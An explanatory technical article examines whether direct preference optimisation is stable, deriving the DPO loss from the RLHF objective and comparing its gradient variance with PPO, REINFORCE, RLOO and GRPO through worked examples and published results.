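# Is direct preference optimisation (DPO) stable? Gradient variance and the conditions under which training fails

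## What is DPO, and what did its authors mean by calling it stable?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for adjusting a language model to favour the kind of answer people prefer. Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a longer procedure in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. Developers still use DPO. *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on RLHF lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from 2025, among the models trained with it or a close variant.

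Rafailov and colleagues called DPO stable, in contrast to RLHF, and others adopted the description. To understand what "stable" could mean here, we need to know what DPO computes and what it replaced.

### The procedure DPO replaced

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in $y$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called a policy.

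OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the usual three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write demonstrations of good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. In the second, people compare answers the model has produced, and a reward model learns from the comparisons to give each answer a numerical score. In the third, the language model learns to produce answers that score higher. OpenAI used about 13,000 training prompts for the first stage, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third.

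The step from comparisons to scores needs an assumption about how preferences arise, and the common choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The model allows for disagreement, which is necessary because people differ in their preferences. OpenAI's labellers, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not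 change the loss. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

In the last stage the policy should earn high reward without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ (beta) sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

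The average in this objective runs over responses that the policy itself writes, and nobody can differentiate through the drawing of a discrete token. Hence the reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for simulated robots and Atari games. It belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods, which estimate the direction of improvement as

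$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\big]$$

For a language model, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ is the text before it. The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the outcome was than expected at that point. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The expectation comes from a separate network, the value model, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes as estimating the expected value of an incomplete response under the current policy. This expectation serves as a baseline, and subtracting it from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

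PPO also limits how far the policy moves on each batch of sampled responses, whereas the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference policy. PPO makes several passes over the batch, tracking the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the batch was drawn. Once an update has moved this ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. In a test on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues found that the algorithm averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

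An RLHF run with PPO involves four networks (policy, reference policy, reward model and value model) and a loop in which the policy keeps generating new text. The parts can go wrong separately. For example, OpenAI kept its reward model at 6 billion parameters partly because training one at 175 billion could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model. DPO's inventors described this procedure as unstable, but Schulman and colleagues had introduced PPO with much the same promise as DPO's. They claimed "stability and reliability" for PPO and named success without hyperparameter tuning as a goal for the field.

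### From the reward objective to a classification loss

DPO starts from the same penalised objective. Rafailov and colleagues first work out which policy maximises it, for any reward function $r$ whatever. Writing the KL divergence as an average over the policy's own responses puts everything under one expectation:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

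Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move into the denominator of the fraction:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{h(x,y)} \right], \qquad h(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If the denominator $h$ were a probability distribution over responses, the expression would be the KL divergence between $\pi$ and it, and the answer would be immediate, because a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. It fails to be a distribution only because its values do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum,

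$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

repairs this. $Z(x)$, the partition function, depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy but not on $\pi$, so it shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the location of the optimum alone. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two answers with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time when beta is 1, 88% when beta is 0.5, and more than 99.9% when beta is 0.1.

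For real text the formula is no use as a recipe, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. The step that makes DPO work is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it drops out of the difference. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and asking that the observed labels be as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

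$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Each of the two logarithms is a log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. Their difference $m_\theta$ is the margin. The loss is that of a yes-or-no classifier whose score is beta times the margin. DPO needs no reward model, value model or sampling during training. Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code and notes that the reference policy's probabilities can be computed once in advance and stored.

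Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO's log-ratio form can represent every reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability. Rewards that differ only by such a term produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so the change of variables loses no generality in this respect. But the proof concerns only the optimum and assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels. It doesn't cover the path that training takes or the responses that appear in no pair. The KL penalty also works differently. PPO computes it on text the policy has just written, whereas in DPO it enters only through beta and the reference probabilities inside the margin, and only for the responses in the dataset.

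### The gradient and its two factors

The derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(-u)$, and the reference policy is frozen, so its terms vanish on differentiation. That leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma(-\beta\, m_\theta)}_{\text{scalar weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)}_{\text{difference of log-probability gradients}}\Big]$$

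(The paper's appendix has the two responses the wrong way round in its version of this formula. The main text is right, and Lambert gives every intermediate step.)

The difference of gradients gives the direction of a training step: it adds the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and subtracts the one that raises the log-probability of the rejected response. The scalar weight scales the step for each pair, and the reference policy affects the gradient only through this weight. When the policy starts out identical to the reference policy, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight rises towards 1 for pairs that the policy orders wrongly and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. With beta at 0.1, the weight is 0.27 at a margin of 10 and less than 0.01 at a margin of 50. With beta at 0.5, it is below 0.01 at a margin of 10. A pair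 therefore stops contributing at a smaller margin when beta is larger.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the weight keeps the model from degenerating. Their evidence is a baseline they call unlikelihood, which maximises the log-probability of preferred responses and minimises that of rejected ones. If the two terms count equally, its gradient is the DPO gradient without the weight, up to a constant factor. Given Reddit posts to summarise, a model trained this way wrote a few words and then repeated "when" to the end of the sample. Rafailov and colleagues blamed unconstrained minimisation of likelihood and left the baseline out of their two larger experiments. They print only two samples, but these show that raising and lowering log-probabilities is not safe in itself, so any stability DPO has must come from the weight shrinking soon enough.

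### The claim and the evidence for it

In the abstract, Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight" and say it removes the need for, among other things, "performing significant hyperparameter tuning". Later they say it needs "almost no" or "virtually no" tuning. They do not define "stable", but they are comparing DPO with RLHF, which they call "a complex and often unstable procedure". They offer only one mechanism for the difference, arguing that PPO's gradient can have high variance without a good baseline, whereas DPO does not need a baseline.

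The experiments in the DPO paper measure how good the finished models are. The paper does not report gradient variance or the spread of results across repeated DPO runs.

The most controlled experiment used film reviews. GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI language model, had to continue the first few tokens of a review in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. A true reward is rarely available, and having one let the team plot the reward each method achieved against its KL divergence from the reference policy. They made 22 training runs across all the methods, using beta values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO and four different KL targets for PPO. DPO achieved the most reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the true reward. PPO was a strong baseline, since the team had normalised its rewards and tuned its hyperparameters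 further.

The sweep covers a hundredfold range of beta to trace out the trade-off between reward and divergence, which beta controls. DPO's whole curve lies above PPO's, but this is not quite a test of robustness, because it does not show that a carelessly chosen beta would still give a good model. The sweep also does not appear to have varied the learning rate, which is described as $10^{-6}$ by default, after a warm-up of 150 steps.

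The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and GPT-J, the paper's largest model at 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at sampling temperature 0 (where the model always picks its most probable token). In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries, sampled at temperature 0.25, to PPO's best ones 58% of the time. DPO also kept its quality better as the temperature rose, while PPO's could fall to the level of the untrained base model. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%. These results favour DPO, but a four-point lead in one training set-up is modest, and a finished model's tolerance of sampling temperature is weak evidence of how smoothly it trained.

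Rafailov and colleagues also say they "did not meaningfully tune" beta for summarisation. Yet their appendix gives a value of 0.5 for that task and a default of 0.1 for the other two tasks. The 0.5 may have been a first guess that happened to work, but the paper contains no comparison showing how much the choice mattered. Lambert recalls that after the paper came out in May 2023, it took people until about the autumn to find the data and settings that made DPO work.

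The dialogue experiment is the weakest as a comparison with PPO. The team trained Pythia-2.8B, an openly available base model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own preferred answers. But for PPO they relied on a checkpoint that someone else had trained and released, and they found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the untuned Pythia-2.8B. That failure may reflect a bad training run, a bad configuration or a mismatch with the test, so it is weak evidence about PPO. As a substitute, they used a reward model to pick the best of 128 sampled answers, which they call "a rough proxy" for what PPO would achieve, and DPO matched that.

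The dialogue runs also show the paper's only hint of a problem with DPO itself. Performance peaked quickly and then fell slightly as training continued. In their discussion, Rafailov and colleagues ask whether this was over-optimisation, where true quality declines while the training objective keeps improving, but they leave the question open.

### Four properties that go by the name "stable"

Other researchers have repeated the claim more often than they have explained what "stable" means. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, credit DPO with better training stability than RLHF, and Lambert calls it "more stable" than online reinforcement learning. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a paper on running DPO in repeated rounds, says that DPO is "often more stable to train" and soon after warns that it can end in degraded text or mode collapse. These statements need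 not contradict each other, because "stable" is used for at least four different properties.

Low gradient variance means that the gradient estimate changes little from one random batch or sample to the next. One can measure it directly by computing the gradient on many batches at the same point in training. The 2023 argument against PPO is about this property. *BiasGRPO* (2026), a paper on reducing social bias in language models, is also partly referring to it when it says that a dataset collected in advance makes DPO less prone to the training instability of reinforcement learning.

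Training converges to a well-defined solution if minimising the loss leads to one policy, fixed by the data, beta and the reference policy. This fails if many policies fit equally well or if the loss can keep falling forever. *Reg-DPO* (2025), on video generation, uses "intrinsic instability" for a failure of this kind, in which the DPO loss constrains only the gap between the two responses, so the gap can widen while both probabilities rise or both fall.

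The claim that DPO needs little tuning implies that it is stable in the sense that moderate changes to its settings, reference policy or preference pairs leave the result much the same. Testing this requires training and comparing many models, which takes far more compute than watching a single loss curve. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, and found that at 4 billion parameters the worst combinations of learning rate and beta left a model worse than the SFT checkpoint it started from.

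A user would notice if the model's answers, during or after training, became worse than those of the model it started from. By this standard, the repeated "when" is an extreme failure, and the late decline on the dialogue task may be a mild one.

A method can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the gradient of the unlikelihood baseline would have no sampling noise if it were computed on the whole dataset at once. But the baseline's objective has no minimum, because pushing the probability of a rejected response closer to zero always lowers it further, and the model trained on it generated gibberish.

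## Does DPO avoid the gradient noise of PPO?

Whether DPO's gradient is less noisy than PPO's depends largely on how good PPO's baseline is. Rafailov and colleagues are right that PPO needs a good baseline to keep its gradient steady and that DPO needs none. But PPO does have a baseline, and the preference labels add noise to DPO's gradient.

### Why sampled rewards give a noisy gradient

Policy-gradient methods need the derivative of an average whose weights, the probabilities of the responses, depend on the parameters. For one prompt, leaving the KL penalty aside,

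$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses. Sampling one response and multiplying its reward by $\nabla\log\pi$ therefore gives an estimate that is correct on average. This estimator goes by the name REINFORCE, and statisticians call $\nabla\log\pi$ the score.

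A single estimate of the gradient can be far from the true value. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a reward of 11 and B with a reward of 10. The policy has one parameter, a logit $\theta$, and gives A the probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$, both responses have probability 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p = 0.5$ for A and $-p = -0.5$ for B, so the estimate is 5.5 if the policy samples A and −5 if it samples B. The true gradient is the mean of the two, 0.25, and the standard deviation is 5.25. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient would require averaging 441 samples.

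Nearly all of this noise comes from the ten points that the two responses have in common. Adding a constant to every reward adds that constant times the score to each estimate. The mean gradient does not change, because the probabilities always sum to one and the score therefore averages to zero under the policy. With rewards of 1 and 0 in place of 11 and 10, the estimates would be 0.5 and 0, which still have a mean of 0.25 but a standard deviation of only 0.25.

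Longer responses make the gradient noisier. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that a response's score is a sum with one term per token, so its variance grows with length. The reward usually arrives only at the end, so the same noisy number multiplies every term in the sum.

### How PPO and its relatives reduce the noise

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward removes the part shared by both responses. In the example, a baseline of 10.5 gives a gradient estimate of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for A and $-0.5 \times -0.5 = 0.25$ for B, so there is no noise. If the baseline is off by $e$ points, the standard deviation is $0.5\,|e|$, so an error of one point produces noise twice as large as the gradient.

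The average reward is the natural choice of baseline, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as the one that minimises the variance. That is true in the example, but not in general. The quantity to minimise is the average of $(r-b)^2\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2$. Setting its derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives the formula that Li and colleagues start from:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2\big]}$$

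The best baseline is an average reward in which responses with large scores count for more. Suppose the policy has learned to give A a probability of 0.9. The average reward is now 10.9, but B's score is nine times the size of A's, so the best baseline is 10.1. Using 10.1 as the baseline removes the noise entirely, while using 10.9 gives the gradient estimate a standard deviation of 0.24, against a true gradient of 0.09.

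In practice nobody knows the average reward either. PPO trains its value model to predict it. A cheaper method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each one's baseline:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

With two samples in the original example, this gives 0.5 when the responses differ and 0 when they are the same. The mean is again 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.25.

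Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now common for training on mathematics, also subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Many PPO implementations similarly normalise advantages over a whole batch. The division keeps the size of updates steady, but it cannot make the estimate for a given prompt more informative, because it scales the signal and the noise together. It can even do harm when all the responses to a prompt earn nearly the same reward. The expected gradient is then close to zero, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that scaling the rewards up amplifies what may be mostly noise.

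PPO can reduce variance further by accepting some bias. It can use the value model's prediction partway through a response in place of the actual outcome. A parameter $\lambda$ controls the mixture. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate uses the whole outcome, and at $\lambda = 0$ it relies on the prediction for the next step. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces variance, but errors in the value model then bias the gradient.

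PPO's clipping has no effect on the gradient during the first pass over a batch, however noisy the gradient is, because the probability ratio is exactly 1. On later passes, clipping limits how far a noisy batch can move the policy.

### The missing normalisation term

The DPO paper makes its case against PPO in a short theoretical section on actor-critic algorithms, the family in which a policy (the actor) learns alongside a value model (the critic). Rafailov and colleagues restate the RLHF problem as bringing the policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Putting in the formula for $\pi^*$ turns this into maximising

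$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The usual objective omits the middle term. Because this term depends only on the prompt, omitting it does not change the optimum, but including it would provide a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the term as the "soft value function" of the reference policy, a kind of average of the rewards that policy would earn, weighted towards the highest ones, and more strongly when beta is small. In the two-response example, with the policy equal to the reference and beta at 0.1, the term is 10.93, and subtracting it reduces the standard deviation from 5.25 to 0.22.

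The $-\beta\log Z(x)$ term matters most at the end of training. By the definition of $\pi^*$, the bracket equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_\theta)$. Once the policy reaches $\pi^*$, this is zero for every response, and so is every sampled gradient estimate. Without the term, the bracket would equal $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response, and each sample would still move the policy even though it is already optimal.

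*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves the same property for on-policy distillation, in which a student model samples responses and learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives them. This objective is the one above with the teacher in place of $\pi^*$, up to the factor beta. Its gradient noise vanishes when the student matches the teacher exactly, while fine-tuning the student on responses sampled from the teacher remains noisy. When the student is far from the teacher, the on-policy gradient estimate can be the noisier of the two, and under specific conditions it can be noisier by an arbitrarily large factor.

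The algebra in the DPO paper is sound, and it shows that policy-gradient training with no offset for each prompt is needlessly noisy. PPO, however, subtracts a learned value. Rafailov and colleagues' only comment on this is that a value function "can also be difficult to optimize". They add that earlier work used the reward of a human-written response as the baseline, which amounts to estimating that offset from one sample. They do not measure a value model's error.

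DPO's reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, needs no baseline because its normalisation term is always zero. But DPO never computes the estimator that a baseline would improve. The loss for training RLHF's reward model needs no baseline either, since it too depends only on the difference between two responses. Not needing a baseline therefore rules out one source of noise in DPO, but doesn't show how much noise remains. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) instead links DPO's stability to not having to train separate reward and policy models, an explanation based on the number of components in training.

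There is now better evidence that value models are hard to train. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, tracked how much of the variation in outcomes a value model accounts for,

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - \hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

where $G$ is the final reward and $\hat V$ the prediction. If this is negative, the value model adds more noise than it removes, and a constant baseline would be better. When they trained a language model with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they found the predictions worse than a constant for about the first 150 steps. Gradient norms were high during this period and the success rate was low and erratic. Training the value model for 200 steps before the policy began to learn gave faster and steadier progress. They also took a value model that had finished training, on a different puzzle, and added random noise to its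 predictions. Performance fell as the noise increased, and at the highest level training collapsed.

These experiments support Rafailov and colleagues' remark, but they don't show that using a value model is a bad idea. PPO's final success rate on FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game, was 61%, against 23% for GRPO, which has no value model. PPO also did better on Sokoban and a web-shopping task, and the two were about equal on mathematics. None of the four tasks used a reward learned from human preferences.

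### DPO on the same two responses

Suppose people now compare A and B, and DPO trains on their labels. The policy starts equal to the reference, so the margin is zero and the scalar weight is one half. The difference between the two scores is $0.5 - (-0.5) = 1$. With beta at 0.1, each pair contributes $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$ to the logit's update direction if the label favours A, and −0.05 if it favours B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of one point means that 73% of labels favour A. The contribution per pair therefore has a mean of 0.023 and a standard deviation of 0.044.

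DPO's gradient has a smaller standard deviation than PPO's without a baseline (0.044 against 5.25), but it also has a smaller mean. Their noise should be compared by the ratio of mean to standard deviation, because multiplying a loss by ten multiplies both by ten, and a tenfold cut in the learning rate undoes the change. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines this ratio as the signal-to-noise ratio of each parameter's gradient, and cites 2008 experiments by Roberts and Tedrake in which it tracked how well a policy learned from a fixed number of trials.

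| Estimate | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no baseline, one response | 0.25 | 5.25 | 0.05 |
| Policy gradient, soft value (10.93) as baseline | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.16 |
| Policy gradient, average reward (10.5) as baseline | 0.25 | 0 | no noise |
| RLOO, two responses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| DPO, one labelled pair | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.52 |

DPO's ratio is about eleven times that of a policy gradient with no baseline, but lower than that of any version with a reasonable one. The value model would have to be wrong by 0.96 points, almost the whole gap between the two responses, before PPO's ratio fell to DPO's. The example shows that DPO has no built-in advantage over a policy gradient with a good baseline, although a prompt with two possible answers is much simpler than real text, where a value model has far more to predict.

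The comparison favours PPO in one respect, because it takes the rewards of 11 and 10 as given. A reward model has to learn them from the same noisy labels. If it were trained on only one comparison of A and B, it would have a 27% chance of ranking them wrongly, and PPO would then follow the wrong gradient even with no sampling noise. Label errors cause a fixed error in PPO's reward, which more sampling cannot average out. In DPO they cause variation between batches, and any error that remains in the dataset as a whole affects DPO too.

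DPO's label noise also persists. In this example, each pair contributes beta times the difference between its label (1 if it favours A, 0 otherwise) and the policy's predicted probability that the label is 1. The prediction changes during training, but the spread of the labels does not, so the standard deviation stays at 0.044 while the mean shrinks to zero. The policy gradient with the soft value subtracted, by contrast, has no noise at the optimum.

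### What the DPO loss limits and what it leaves open

There is still a good theoretical reason to expect less gradient noise from DPO. It does not sample from the policy during training, so apart from minor effects such as dropout, the only randomness comes from how preference pairs are assigned to batches. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset would remove that randomness too. PPO cannot compute its gradient exactly in this way, because even with a fixed set of prompts it would have to sum over every possible response.

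The loss also has a convenient shape. As a function of the margin $m$, for one pair, it is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$, with derivatives

$$\ell'(m) = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad \ell''(m) = \beta^2\,\sigma(\beta m)\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The second derivative is always positive, so the loss is convex in the margin. Because $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, the slope never exceeds $\beta$ in size, and because $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$ is largest at $z=0$, the curvature never exceeds $\beta^2/4$. For $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are 0.1 and 0.0025. A pair's weight in the gradient therefore never exceeds $\beta$, however badly the policy orders the pair. In REINFORCE, the reward multiplies the score, and the method does not bound the reward.

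These properties carry over to the parameters for log-linear policies, a simple class in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features minus a normalising term. The normalising term cancels in the margin, so the margin is linear in the weights and DPO becomes ordinary logistic regression. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that, in this setting, gradient descent with a learning rate of order $1/\beta^2$ shrinks the gap to the lowest achievable loss by at least a constant factor at every step.

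A large language model is not log-linear. Its margin is a nonlinear function of its parameters, so a loss that is convex in the margin need not be convex in the parameters. The proof is therefore weak evidence about how a real model trains.

The ceiling on the slope has a similar limitation. By the chain rule, the length of the gradient for one pair is at most

$$\beta\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\|$$

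and nothing in the loss limits the second factor. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), the bound on the DPO gradient contains a term that depends on the length of the responses and on how strongly the model's outputs react to its parameters.

Single tokens show how much this factor can vary. For a token $y_t$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's output logits has the squared length

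$$1 - 2\,\pi_\theta(y_t) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the policy gives one token a probability of 99% and a single alternative 1%, the length is 0.014 when the response contains the likely token and 1.4 when it contains the unlikely one. PPO would sample the unlikely token only once in a hundred times. DPO trains on whatever the dataset contains, and a response written by a person or another model may be full of tokens that the policy finds improbable. On the other hand, the subtraction can help, since the gradients from any opening words that the two responses share cancel exactly. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly analyses the gradient of a pair as a scalar weight times a direction, both of which can vary, and their actual variation is a matter for measurement.

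Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, go further and argue that PPO's updates are steadier. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, they found that DPO made larger updates than a PPO-like method to responses far from the policy's distribution when the preference pairs did not come from that distribution. The methods behaved similarly when the pairs did come from it. This raises a reasonable concern about where the data come from, but is poor evidence on gradient noise. They analyse how much updates vary across responses, not from one batch to the next, and their stand-in for PPO is a pairwise loss with no sampling. They also assume that the gradients for different responses are nearly orthogonal. Finally, they prove a lower bound on the PPO-like variance, but showing that it is smaller than DPO's would require an upper bound.

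### Does the variance matter for a pretrained model?

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, think that noise in PPO's gradient mostly does not cause trouble for RLHF in practice. PPO comes from a field where training starts with a random policy and a noisy update can be ruinous. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a language model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so Ahmadian and colleagues expect large, destructive updates to be rare.

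To test this they trained Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward increased with $\lambda$, and the setting with the most variance and the least bias did best. Clipping had been active for less than 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off did no harm. They then compared finished models, with GPT-4 judging each model's answers against reference answers:

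| Method | Summaries (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

REINFORCE, with only a running average of past rewards as its baseline, beat PPO in every comparison and beat DPO on summaries. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that policy-gradient noise is what makes RLHF difficult. But Ahmadian and colleagues plotted rewards and did not measure gradient variance, and even at $\lambda = 1$ their estimator subtracted a learned baseline, which is itself a way to reduce variance. They showed that reducing variance by adding bias gave worse results, which is a weaker finding than that variance is harmless. RLOO, their best method, reduces variance without adding bias by averaging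 several samples and using a better baseline, but it also uses more responses per prompt, which could explain some of its advantage.

Their responses were also short, with average lengths in the Llama dialogue runs ranging from about 16 tokens for PPO to 104 for DPO. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, on mathematics problems with much longer responses, up to 8,192 tokens. Runs with GRPO and RLOO improved for hundreds of steps, but then the gradient norm rose sharply and the scores collapsed. They replaced the group average with a separate baseline for each token position, weighting each response's reward by the squared gradient length it had accumulated so far. They approximate the squared length with the logit formula above, since computing it exactly would need a separate backward pass for every token. Training then remained stable, and four samples per problem did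 as well as 32. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the best score during training was 30.3%, against 25.3% for GRPO and 24.4% for RLOO.

Since the baseline was the main thing that changed, this is fairly strong evidence that variance contributed to the collapses, though it was probably not the only cause. Correcting for differences between the policy that generated the responses and the policy being trained also reduced the problem on single-turn tasks, but not when the model used tools over several turns. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes this mismatch as inevitable in practical systems, so the nearly on-policy conditions that Ahmadian and colleagues found may not be typical.

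*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) measured gradient noise directly at several checkpoints, holding the total number of sampled responses fixed. The gradient was consistently noisier with eight responses per prompt than with one response each for eight times as many prompts, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains. Part of the noise therefore comes from which prompts are in the batch. A better baseline for each prompt does not remove that part, and it also affects DPO, which trains on batches of prompts too.

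These results give mixed support to the claim in the DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues tested film reviews, summaries and single-turn dialogue, and there is weak evidence that gradient variance holds back reinforcement learning in tasks of that kind. The evidence is much stronger for long chains of reasoning, which they did not test.

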